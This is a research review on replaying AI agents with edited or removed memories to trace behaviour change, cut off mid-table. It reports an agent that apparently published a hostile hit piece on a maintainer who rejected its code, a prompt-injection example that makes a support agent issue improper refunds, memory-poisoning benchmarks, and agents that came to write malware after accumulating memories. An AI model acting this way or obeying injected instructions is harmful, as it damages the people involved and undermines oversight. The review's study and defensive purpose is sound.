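# Counterfactual replay and ablation of AI agents' memories and interaction histories

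## What does it mean to say that an agent's history changed its behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send messages, run programs and edit files as well as produce text. Many agents also keep records between sessions and read them back later. These agents are called stateful because their behaviour depends on information from earlier interactions. After some weeks of use, a stateful agent may act differently than it did at first. Researchers have two main ways to find out which part of the history caused the change. They can return the agent to an earlier point, change or remove some of the information it had stored or received, and run it again. If a developer has retrained the model on its own conversations, researchers can instead try to trace the change in the model back to particular training inputs.

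### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required a human who understood the changes to stand behind any new code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that called him prejudiced and insecure, as he recounted in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

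The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later with a statement, which Shambaugh reprinted on his blog, The Shamblog. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that links a language model to messaging channels, stored files and a scheduler. The operator had switched it between several models from several companies and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. According to the statement, the operator neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up.

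The operator also released SOUL.md, the file OpenClaw uses to give an agent its personality. It was a page of plain English that described the agent as "a scientific programming God". One line was headed "Don't stand down" and another "Champion Free Speech". The file also included, near the end, the words "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to update it. The operator did not know when the two combative lines were added or who had changed them. The agent had spent time early on using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked something up there.

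Shambaugh set out three explanations and put odds on them:

- The agent wrote and published the post with almost no human involvement (75%).
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).
- There was no autonomous agent, and a human wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it (5%).

Shambaugh's 75% covers two possibilities, and he did not divide it between them. The operator may have written a combative file and then paid no attention, or the agent may have rewritten its own file a little at a time until it became combative. The misspellings ("Your a", "ammendment") point to a human author. Other lines read like machine prose, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator wrote some lines and the agent wrote others.

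His case for autonomy rests partly on timing. He reported in an earlier instalment on The Shamblog that the agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. This is good evidence that software generated the text, but weaker evidence about the second explanation, since the operator could have messaged the agent at any time in those 59 hours.

Three kinds of record would have helped. The first is the history of SOUL.md, which Shambaugh publicly asked for because dated versions would show when each line appeared. Conversation logs would show whether the operator had asked for an attack and what the agent had been reading. The operator also kept switching models, so running the same agent again would require a record of which model was running at which hour. Some of these records may have existed. The documentation page OpenClaw's *agent workspace*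 recommends keeping an agent's files in a private repository under git, the standard tool for tracking versions of files. OpenClaw automatically makes new workspaces into repositories if git is present, but a repository holds only the versions that someone commits to it. OpenClaw stores session transcripts separately. Outsiders had little beyond the agent's public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub.

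With all three records, an investigator could have run a counterfactual replay, which means restoring an agent to an earlier point, changing part of its history and letting it continue. The investigator would restore this agent to the moment when Shambaugh closed the request and delete the line about not standing down. They would run the agent from that point many times, with and without the line, and count the attacks in each case.

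Dated versions of the file can show who wrote a line, but not whether it affected the agent's behaviour. A replay from the moment of the rejection can show that, but its result would be the same whoever had written the line. Distinguishing between Shambaugh's two versions of the autonomous story therefore requires the file history.

Fuller records are possible. In the same month, a group at Northeastern University ran its own OpenClaw agents and logged what they wrote. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) covers three agents over 22 days and 335 sessions, with 707 writes or edits to their text files. In one incident, someone took over an agent's identity, and the log contains the full text of that agent's long-term memory from a week before the attack and from two points during it. This record is still incomplete, because the agent later went back to its old name in a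 separate session, and the log has no overwrite of the memory file from that session.

### Three places where history can act

The first is the current conversation. A language model produces each reply from the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, the exchange so far and anything else the software adds. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. One of them asked an agent called Ash, in a private channel, whether it remembered their exchange in another channel. Ash replied that it did not, because it retained only what was in its memory files. The researcher then pasted in the transcript, which put the old exchange back in Ash's context, and Ash began apologising for the mistakes in it.

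The second place is the memory store, the files or database where an agent keeps records between sessions. The agent retrieves some of these records for each task. Many of them are self-written notes, meaning text the agent saved for later use, including summaries, lessons and descriptions of its own character. Shapira and colleagues describe how OpenClaw handles these notes. It inserts SOUL.md, the operating instructions and several other files into the context on every turn. It inserts MEMORY.md, the curated long-term memory, only in private sessions, so the same agent has more of its history in context in a private chat than in a group chat. The agent also reads daily logs because it is instructed to, and it has a search tool for older notes. It can rewrite all of these files, including its operating instructions.

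Before OpenClaw compresses a conversation that has grown too long, it gives the agent a silent extra turn to save anything important. The agent also reviews its daily logs from time to time and copies the important parts into long-term memory, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Each of these steps rewrites the material and can distort it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a mild user preference that grows stronger with every summary until the agent acts against what the user actually wanted. The same work distinguishes memory drift, where stored knowledge departs from the truth, from goal drift, where accumulated biases in memory pull behaviour away from the original instructions. An agent can have a lot of memory drift but little goal drift if the incorrect notes don't affect what it chooses to do.

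A stored note can affect an agent's reply only if it enters the context or shaped something else that did. An investigator looking for the cause of a reply therefore needs to know what the agent retrieved as well as what it had stored. Deleting a conversation after the agent has summarised it leaves the summary in place.

The third place is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In an ordinary OpenClaw set-up, they stay fixed however long the agent runs. If someone retrains the model on its interactions, the weights change, and the history they then carry can't be opened and read like a file. Deleting the old logs then has no effect on the model. An investigator has to use training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to the model's behaviour.

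*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides persistent agents more finely, into five layers: pretraining, later alignment training, self-description, memory, and changes to the weights during use. The first two are the agent's starting point, and its history accumulates in the other three. Tallam rates self-description as highly observable, memory as moderately observable, and weights as very hard to observe. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound enough. Anyone can compare two versions of a character file line by line. A person reading a memory can see what the agent stored, but not how much it will affect a later decision, and can learn almost nothing from a list of changed weights.

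None of this covers an operator who switches the agent's model, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The files stay the same but a different model processes them, so behaviour can change sharply with no cause in the agent's history.

### Changed, or exposed?

Value drift here means a lasting change, after deployment, in what an agent's behaviour favours or avoids. Measuring it requires observations from at least two points in time. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses a simple measure for simulated people played by language models. It compares, on a five-point scale, the values a persona expressed in its first two conversations with those it expressed over its whole history. Under the stricter scoring, 1.9% of personas drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B did. The whole history includes the first two conversations, which will hide some of the change. The larger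 limitation is that such a figure can show that behaviour changed but not what caused the change.

The alternative to drift is a latent disposition, a tendency the trained model had before deployment but had not shown. Suppose MJ Rathbun's model would have written an attack on almost any maintainer who turned it down, given a little encouragement to hold its ground. Then the weeks of use changed nothing important and only gave it an occasion to attack. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the character file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get past a model's safety training. This may mean that the tendency was easy to trigger all along, but it is also consistent with a slow build-up of context that mattered more than any one line.

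The right fix depends on whether the hostility came from the agent's notes or from the model. If a note made the agent hostile, its owner can delete the note and restrict what the agent may write to that file. If the hostility was in the model, deleting the note repairs only that agent. Every other agent built on the model still has the tendency, and whoever trains the model would have to fix it. The distinction also matters for testing before release. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that models with memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, so their alignment may change during use. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that starts its deployment aligned, or schemes only occasionally, could become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. A test of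 the newly deployed agent could miss this change.

Both ways of investigating start from a counterfactual question: what would the agent have done had this input been absent? The same agent can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so the answer has to be a difference between probabilities. For one item in MJ Rathbun's history it would be

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{full history}) - P(\text{attack} \mid \text{history without the item}).$$

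Removing or neutralising one part of a system to see what changes is called ablation, a term also used for experiments on the insides of models. If the agent attacked in 30 of 100 replays with the line about not standing down and in 5 of 100 without it (invented numbers), the line would have raised the attack rate by about 25 percentage points. A difference that large would make the line a cause of the attack, but it would not show whether the line gave the agent a new value or brought out an old one.

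### Why wiping everything settles little

If an agent's weights are fixed, erasing its whole memory and restoring its original instructions must bring back its old behaviour, so the result is no evidence about what any memory did. The companies that serve these models keep no state between calls, so the wiped agent sends the model exactly the input that a new agent would send. Tallam makes this point about a condition planned for a follow-up study. The restored prompt with cleared memory gives the same input as the control, so its measured drift is zero "by construction", apart from random variation.

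A full wipe can still serve as a check. If the wiped agent still behaves differently, either something outside the memory has changed, perhaps the model version, or the wipe was incomplete. An incomplete wipe is a real possibility here, because the Northeastern agents installed software and wrote their own start-up scripts, and MJ Rathbun had a public blog that it could have read again. Putting the wiped agent through the same rejection would also show whether it needed any history to write the attack. But a full wipe treats the history as a single block, and finding the responsible part requires removing some of it and keeping the rest.

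Tallam's first experiment did this on a small scale. The agent's baseline self-description asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version asked for brief, decisive ones. Under the edited description, the agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, had repeated interactions with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the baseline description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the decisive style showed in the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

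| Self-description | Memories | Decisive-style score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Baseline, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

About two-thirds of the shift survived the restoration: (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The middle rows show that the memories made no difference to the score while the edited description was in place. Someone who had removed only the memories would have seen the score stay at 7.0 and might have concluded that the memories did nothing, even though they were enough on their own to maintain most of the new style.

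This result is thin because it rests on five tasks, one model family and a model as judge, and Tallam's second pilot complicates it. In that pilot, the memory was a fixed set of 50 generic technical questions and answers, none about being decisive. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the control's. For GPT-4o mini, the distance was 0.153 with the edited description alone and 0.149 after the baseline description was restored with the 50 items in the context. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the distances were 0.130 and 0.145. The pilot compared each control answer with itself, so it doesn't show how much two unchanged runs would differ. Tallam accepts that the pilot cannot distinguish an influence carried by memory from the effect of adding any extra text to the context.

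## How is an agent re-run with part of its history changed?

The quickest way to look for the cause of an agent's behaviour is to read the transcript, or have a language model read it. But a transcript only shows what the agent had in its context and what it did next, so the reader has to guess what it would have done if its context had been different. Researchers have measured how good these guesses are, mostly on agents that failed at a single task, and found them poor enough that re-running the agent is worth the effort.

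### How well do transcript judges do?

Who&When is a benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which a judge has to name the step that caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best language-model judges named the right step about 14% of the time. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that the accuracy of reasoning models is generally below 10%.

Scores on a newer benchmark are much higher. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some step, injecting one error and letting the agent continue. The benchmark includes only runs whose outcome changed from success to failure, as *ReCast* (2026) describes, so the step with the error is known. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested models on 311 of these runs, all by one agent playing a text game. GPT-4.1 found the step with the error in 58.8%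 of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Each run has 30 steps, so guessing would score about 3%.

Most of the difference between 14% and 59% must come from the benchmark rather than the skill of the judges, since GPT-4.1 and o3 both date from April 2025. Injected errors also leave traces. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step on its own, and it found 95–100% of the faulty steps in the two agent systems that record their reasoning. A judge could therefore score well without checking any step against the rest of the run. The off-the-shelf judges don't seem to have relied on the most obvious trace, the fact that this agent's recorded reasoning stops at the error. When Xu and Gao filled in reasoning after that point, those judges lost at most 9 points, while judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels lost between 31 and 99.

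Chance failures can make the benchmark's labels wrong. If an agent fails one run in five even without an injection, about one in five harmless injections would appear to cause a failure when tested once.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, re-ran a coding agent to test whether model judges can locate its mistakes. They restarted the agent many times from various points in each of 47 failed runs. The share of restarts that succeed from a given point estimates the agent's chance of success there, so a step that ruined the run should lower that share. They asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each also reported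 a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Shen and colleagues typically used only 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step, so a true drop of several points would often measure as zero. About two-thirds of the labels were on runs that went wrong gradually, where no single step accounted for half of the loss. A real mistake can also cause no drop in the success rate if the agent would usually recover from it or would usually have made it anyway. A human annotator working from the same transcripts did only a little better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested labels. But restarting the agent at the steps the judges had named slightly lowered its expected success rate, while restarting it where the measurements suggested raised the rate from 44% to 57%.

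Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning have the same problem on a larger scale, because they want to reward the steps that helped. They use credit signals, which score each step's contribution. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) compared three common signals with replays in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects. The signals were a language model's rating of the step, the increase in the action's probability when the model is given the outcome, and the model's own confidence when it acted. In the version published in August 2026, none of the three identified the steps that mattered better than chance. The outcome-based score mostly reproduced the action's original probability, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

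Zhang's October revision is more cautious. With three replays per action, the judge's ratings now correlate weakly with the replays (a median of 0.114 within a run), and Zhang detected no correlation for the outcome-based score. With sixteen replays, the judge's median correlation was 0.775, although Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of 43 runs and the uncertainty interval extended to zero. The three-replay results may therefore understate the judge's skill because they are noisy. Zhang also used the scores to choose where to intervene after a failure. Positions chosen by confidence or by the outcome-based score beat randomly chosen ones by 3.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −2.1 to 13.3.

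Judges take little compute, so it makes sense to use them to suggest suspect steps. In *REFLECT* (2026), a model names a suspect step and proposes a repair. The system then replays the run with the repair, and whether the outcome changes informs the final attribution.

### Record, restore, edit, continue, compare

A counterfactual replay begins with a record of the original run. For an agent working on one task, the record contains the exact instructions, the messages, each tool call and its result, and the model version and settings. For a stateful agent, it also contains the memory store at each moment and a list of the entries the agent retrieved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, also record the state of the running programs, such as open files and the position in any stream of random numbers.

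The investigator then restores the agent to the chosen point, either by loading a saved snapshot or by running the recorded commands again from the start. Shen and colleagues re-ran the commands in order in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computer environment) and compared every output and every changed file with the record. They masked details that always vary, such as timestamps and temporary file names, and discarded the run if anything else differed. They saved a snapshot every five steps at first and every ten later, so they didn't have to start from the beginning each time.

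They rebuilt 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The other 24 printed values that change from one execution to the next. Their findings therefore apply to repeatable runs, and coding in a container without network access is about as repeatable as agents' work gets. MJ Rathbun worked on the open internet. An investigator would need a simulated GitHub and blog to replay its run, if only because some of the replays would otherwise publish another attack. For the same reason, Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Matching files don't guarantee a faithful restoration either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even a run resumed from a byte-identical snapshot can continue differently from the original.

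Next comes the edit. The investigator changes one thing, such as a line in SOUL.md, and leaves everything else as it was.

The agent then continues from the edited state. Shen and colleagues gave it the recorded messages without adding anything to them, let it use the steps it had left and set a new random seed, so to the agent it appeared to be the same run. Because the agent's behavior is random, each version needs many continuations. They ran an average of 331 continuations for each failed run.

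The last step is to compare the edited continuations with new, unedited ones rather than with the original run. The original run was one draw, and the investigator picked it because it went badly. If an agent attacks in 30% of runs and someone investigates a run in which it did, even an irrelevant edit, such as a change of font, will appear to prevent the attack 70% of the time. After a failure, for example, Zhang measured how much a different action helped by comparing it with fresh runs in which the agent repeated the original action at the same position.

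### Causal Agent Replay

Shah puts this procedure into the form of a structural causal model. Such a model describes a process as a set of variables, each produced from earlier ones by a fixed mechanism. One can then set a variable by hand and let the rest follow. Shah treats an agent's run as the sequence

$$s_0 \rightarrow (a_1, o_1) \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow (a_n, o_n) \rightarrow y.$$

The agent's action at step $k$ is $a_k$, and the tool result it returns is $o_k$. The state $s_k$ is everything the agent bases that action on, including its instructions and the messages so far. The language model turns the state into an action by drawing $a_k$ at random from a distribution that depends on $s_k$. The outcome $y$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a user-supplied function.

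An intervention changes one of these variables, and the agent then makes every later decision again. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, pays it out and sends the customer a polite message. Shah's software offers five operations, and the right-hand column below shows how one might apply each to this agent.

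| Operation | What it does at step $k$ | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Has the same model make the decision again | The agent decides again whether to refund |
| `do_action` | Forces a particular action | The agent asks a supervisor first |
| `do_observation` | Replaces a tool result | The lookup shows that the order never shipped |
| `do_context` | Edits the history the agent sees | The hidden instruction disappears from the message |
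| `do_policy` | Changes the model from this step on | A different model handles the request |

Only `do_context` can test a memory. Shah uses `do_resample` to find the step that settled the outcome. It changes only the random sampling at step $k$, so if outcomes improve when the agent decides again, the original decision mattered.

After the agent decides again at step $k$, it also decides again at every later step, so an early step that had no effect can look as important as the one that caused the harm. Suppose the support agent chooses to refund in 60% of runs and its other steps make no difference (invented numbers). Re-running the agent from the irrelevant order lookup will still avoid the refund 40% of the time, because the agent also makes the refund decision again.

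Shah's point-of-commitment rule defines the decisive step as the latest one whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Deciding again at a later step no longer rescues the run.

Shen and colleagues solve the same problem by subtraction. Write $h_t$ for the history up to and including step $t$, and $V(h_t)$ for the agent's chance of success when it continues from there. The loss at step $t$ is

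$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

Both terms let the later steps play out at random, so their contribution cancels. The losses over a failed run add up to the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, which gives each step a share of the blame. In a failed run, the effect Shah measures at a step is simply $V(h_{t-1})$, because the original run's success was zero. With success meaning no improper refund, the example works out like this:

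| Step | Chance of success if the agent decides again here | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.4 | 0 |
| Decide to refund | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Issue the refund | 0 | 0 |

Both methods select the decision to refund, but they can disagree on longer runs. Suppose step 2 cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20%, and step 9 cuts it from 20% to zero. Shah's rule selects step 9, the last moment at which the run could still have gone well. Shen and colleagues' method selects step 2, where the largest loss happened. Shah's rule is more useful for deciding how late a human can still step in, while Shen and colleagues' method is usually more useful for finding the cause.

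Shah's rule also depends on the number of replays. With few replays, the interval for a late step with a modest effect will include zero, and the rule will pick an earlier step. In a run with dozens of steps, some intervals will exclude zero by chance, and a single false result near the end is enough to make the rule pick the wrong step. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step process with a known decisive step, which it found. This test is a reasonable check on the code, but it is weak evidence of how the rule performs on long runs by real agents.

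Locating the decisive step doesn't explain why the agent took it. In the refund case, the rule locates the decision, but the reason for the decision was a sentence in the customer's message. To establish that, an investigator has to use `do_context` to remove the sentence at the decisive step. For MJ Rathbun, resampling might show that the attack was settled when the agent began researching Shambaugh, but an investigator would have to edit the context to find out whether "Don't stand down" had anything to do with it.

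### Four ways to edit a history

Deleting a piece of text is the obvious edit but often not the best one. It makes the context shorter, which can change behaviour by itself, and it can leave later messages referring to something that is no longer there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit, each of which changes the history the agent sees while the rest of its state stays frozen:

- A repaired history has its errors corrected in place, or a correct record in place of the real one.
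- A changed source keeps the text identical, byte for byte, but attributes it to someone else, for example to a user or another agent instead of the agent itself.
- A length-matched stand-in has the same number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and turns as the original, but harmless content.
- An inserted error puts a mistake, an out-of-date value or a compressed summary where there was none.

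Repairing an error tests whether it was necessary for the behaviour, and inserting an error tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The two results can differ. In Tallam's first experiment, the memories were enough to maintain most of the decisive style but were not necessary for it.

Changing the source matters especially for self-written notes, because an agent may trust its own words more than other people's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which Chen and colleagues placed identical wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they appeared outside the model's own reasoning. These were single claims in short maths and logic problems, so the size of the effect in a working agent is unknown. If the effect carries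 over, a false belief may do more harm in an agent's own note than in an email.

Replacing a memory with a neutral one of the same length deals with the problem that spoiled Tallam's second pilot. If the neutral memory produces the same shift, the content of the original wasn't responsible.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have also designed an experiment that separates these explanations, though they had not run it when they published. From each restored state, the agent would continue with one of eight histories. They would then compare success rates in pairs:

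| Comparison | What it isolates | Repair if the difference is large |
|---|---|---|
| Short history against long, error-free history | Length | None to the content, since the context was simply long |
| Agent's own history with errors corrected against uncorrected | Errors | Edit the history |
| Identical errors labelled as its own against another agent's | Source | Change how the software labels text |

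The three differences do not necessarily add up to the whole decline in performance, because each comes from a different comparison on different text. With 288 restored states and three runs of each history, the researchers expect to detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points. Detecting a smaller effect from one memory would require a larger experiment.

The paper mainly proposes a reporting standard. Under it, anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should restore the agent to a point before the failure, continue it with that item removed, replaced or attributed to someone else, and report the result. They should also report the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original, so that readers can see whether the restoration worked. Alternatively, they can use a less demanding estimation method that someone has already checked against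 real interventions, and state its uncertainty.

Current practice falls far short of this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. The count is rough because the models read summaries of a convenience sample of papers, but a more careful count is unlikely to find that most researchers do this. The standard is sound for claims about particular incidents, but applying it to an agent with thousands of stored notes would be very expensive, so the cheaper alternative will matter more in practice.

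### Removing a memory or removing the event behind it

An investigator can remove something from a stateful agent's history in two ways. They can hide a stored note when the agent retrieves it, or they can return the agent to a point before the event that led to the note, change the event, and let the agent continue from there. With the second method, the agent must write all its later notes again, because the old ones describe events that didn't happen in the new run.

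Take an agent whose code a maintainer rejects rudely on Monday. That evening the agent saves a note that maintainers act in bad faith. On Friday a different maintainer turns down another contribution, and the agent has both Monday's log and its own note in context. With invented numbers, replays of Friday might come out as follows:

| Monday's exchange | Note in memory | Attacks on Friday |
|---|---|---|
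| Rude | As the agent wrote it | 40% |
| Polite | As the agent wrote it | 35% |
| Polite | Written anew after the polite exchange | 10% |

The direct effect of an event is the change in outcome when someone alters the event and holds later events as they were. The total effect is the change when everything after the event unfolds anew. Write $E$ for the rude exchange, $E'$ for the polite one, $n$ for the note the agent actually wrote and $n'$ for the one it writes after a polite exchange. Then

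$$\text{direct effect} = P(\text{attack} \mid E, n) - P(\text{attack} \mid E', n) = 0.40 - 0.35 = 0.05,$$

$$\text{total effect} = P(\text{attack} \mid E, n) - P(\text{attack} \mid E', n') = 0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30.$$

The rude exchange accounts for most of the attacks, almost entirely through the note the agent wrote afterward, so someone who edited only Monday's log would wrongly conclude that the exchange hardly mattered. Strictly, both sides of the second comparison should start on Monday, because the agent might write a different note even when the rude exchange is left in.

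Hiding the note on Friday while leaving Monday's log unchanged measures how much the note contributes to the agent's behaviour now. For an owner who wants to repair the agent, this is the useful measurement, and it takes little compute because only Friday has to be re-run. The test doesn't show whether Monday's exchange was responsible, because the agent might have come to distrust maintainers from some other exchange and written much the same note.

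The total effect of a conversation is much harder to measure, because one conversation can leave traces in several of an agent's files. A note may also combine the conversation with other events, so deleting the note to remove those traces would also remove information about the other events. If nobody recorded which notes came from which conversations, the only safe course is to restore the whole agent to its state before the conversation and re-run everything that followed. The people it dealt with would then have received different messages, and the investigator has to decide what they would have replied.

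Pakhomov and Nijkamp also urge care with direct effects because, if the event changed the world, an edited history may not fit the state the agent is in. For example, if Friday is replayed with a polite Monday but the angry blog post the agent published on Tuesday is still online, the agent sees a combination that would hardly ever arise, and its behaviour there may not be informative. They recommend starting the replay before the event, or changing the history and the world together.

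### DriftGuard, a worked case

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran large-scale paired replays in *DriftGuard* to find which retrieved memories would divert an agent from its task. Some of the stored memories in their benchmarks are harmful. They call such a diversion memory drift, a term also used for incorrect stored knowledge. Memory drift in their sense differs from value drift, because one diverted task doesn't show a lasting change.

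At each step the agent retrieves four memories. Pan and colleagues restore the agent to the moment before it acts and run it until the task ends, first with all four memories unchanged and then again with one memory neutralised at a time. Each run with a neutralised memory is paired with the unchanged run, and both use the same model, tools, environment and random seed. GPT-5.6 Sol neutralises a memory by rewriting it to remove suspected harmful instructions and keep the useful facts. Pan and colleagues keep a pair only if the rewrite removed the suspect part, left the harmless content intact and changed nothing else.

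Four yes-or-no labels record what the rewrite changed:

| Label | When it is "yes" |
|---|---|
| Action change | The agent's next action uses a different tool, different arguments or a different sequence of calls |
| Attack removal | An attack succeeded with the original memory and failed with the rewritten one |
| Violation removal | The agent broke a rule with the original memory and not with the rewritten one |
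| Task recovery | The agent failed the task with the original memory and completed it with the rewritten one |

For the action label, a language model converts each agent's first decision into a fixed format, and ordinary code then compares the two. The other three labels count changes in one direction only, so a rewrite that causes a new attack or breaks a task that had worked gets no label.

Pan and colleagues use an airline-booking agent to illustrate the advantage of re-running an agent over just reading its memories. A routine-looking memory led the agent to leak the user's credentials, and only neutralising that memory prevented the leak. Another retrieved memory was harmless, although it scored as suspicious on the usual measures of content.

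They run each pair three times and take a majority vote on each label. This reduces noise but also discards information. If neutralising a memory prevents an attack in a proportion $p$ of pairs, and the three pairs are independent, the label comes out as "yes" with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is about 0.22, so a memory that makes the difference in three runs out of ten will usually count as harmless. False alarms can also occur. If an attack succeeds half the time with or without a particular memory, a quarter of independent pairs will, by chance, show success with the original memory and failure with the rewritten one, and about 16% of such memories will get the label. Sharing a random seed should lower this figure, but the rewritten memory changes the model's input, so the two runs may soon diverge anyway. Running pairs with no changes would show how often outcomes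 differ this way by chance.

Replaying every memory at every step is far too slow for an agent in use, so Pan and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the labels. It has four outputs, one for each label. Its input includes the task, the run so far, the candidate memory and the other retrieved memories, but excludes anything that happens after the decision. They use the highest of the four outputs as the memory's risk score.

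They assessed it mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged memories that deserve the flag, and a random ranking scores the same as the proportion of harmful memories in the set. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Random ranking | Claude Opus 5, given examples | DriftGuard's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA (medical records) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
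| AgentPoison (driving plans) | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| MPBench (mixed tasks) | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

A model trained on replays beat a much stronger model that only read the memories. The trained model also relied on context. Its score on the driving benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when Pan and colleagues removed the history of the run, and to 0.39 when they shuffled that history. A memory's effect depends on the situation in which the agent retrieves it, so testing it in one situation is not enough to show that it is harmless.

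These scores are good enough to rank memories by how likely they are to be harmful, but not to establish that a particular memory is harmful. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, the predictor catches 55% of the harmful ones on MPBench. Only about 4% of the memories in that set are harmful, so roughly four flags in five would be false. The test also measures agreement with the replay labels, so any errors in those labels carry over into the scores. The method adds only about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay takes roughly twenty times as long.

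DriftGuard's edit is closest to a repaired history, which limits its use for studying value drift. Pan and colleagues tell the rewriting model to remove malicious, unsafe or task-hijacking instructions, but the memories behind the decisive style in Tallam's first experiment contain none. The model might well leave those memories untouched, and the replay would then show no effect. Someone studying gradual change would do better to replace each suspect memory with a neutral one, whether or not it looks harmful.

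Pan and colleagues change one memory at a time and acknowledge that their labels therefore miss interactions. If two retrieved notes are each enough to produce an action, neutralising either one leaves the action in place, so neither is identified as a cause. For such cases, Shah's software estimates Shapley values by averaging an item's contribution over many combinations of the others.

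## What have experiments that edit or remove memories found?

Most experiments on agents' memories are simpler than a full replay of an incident. Researchers give the same model the same tasks with different memories in its context and count how often it does something harmful. They have found large effects, but how to interpret them depends on what the researchers replaced the removed memories with.

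### With memories and without

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, asked a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B to write malicious programs before and after it had built up experience. The agent gained this experience by working on a standard set of real software bugs over three rounds and summarising its attempts as strategies for later use. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the malicious requests and successfully carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and successfully carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining 25%.

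The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come from the text in the context. But Shao and colleagues did not try any other text of the same length, so the test can't show whether the agent's own experience mattered. Strategies for fixing bugs might make a request for malware look like another coding job, but so might a few pages from a programming textbook.

In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a record of past actions and their feedback with a new request for which the most successful past action was a bad choice. In one medical case, the agent offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Seven models gave unsafe answers in about 72% of cases on average, and gave none without the memories. The lack of a control with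 unrelated text matters less here, because such text would be unlikely to lead seven models to the same shortcuts that the records favoured. The researchers wrote the records, so the test can't show how often an agent would collect such records by itself.

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent kept its own records, and gave it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its answers stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when they became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and Shao and colleagues blame that incident. They may well be right, but they inferred this from reading the logs. To test it, they would have to restore the agent to round 50, change the rating and run the next ten rounds many times.

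Removing memories does not always make an agent safer. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave agents a mixture of correct memories and subtly misleading ones. The agents either answered questions on subjects such as health and money or carried out workflows with tools such as email. Xie and colleagues then ran some of the models again with no memories. In the first round of tests, the shares of unsafe responses were:

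| Task | Model | With memories | Without memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.0% | 27.3% |
| Questions | Qwen3-32B | 85.2% | 50.5% |
| Questions | Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.2% | 42.6% |
| Workflows | Qwen3-32B | 77.1% | 78.3% |
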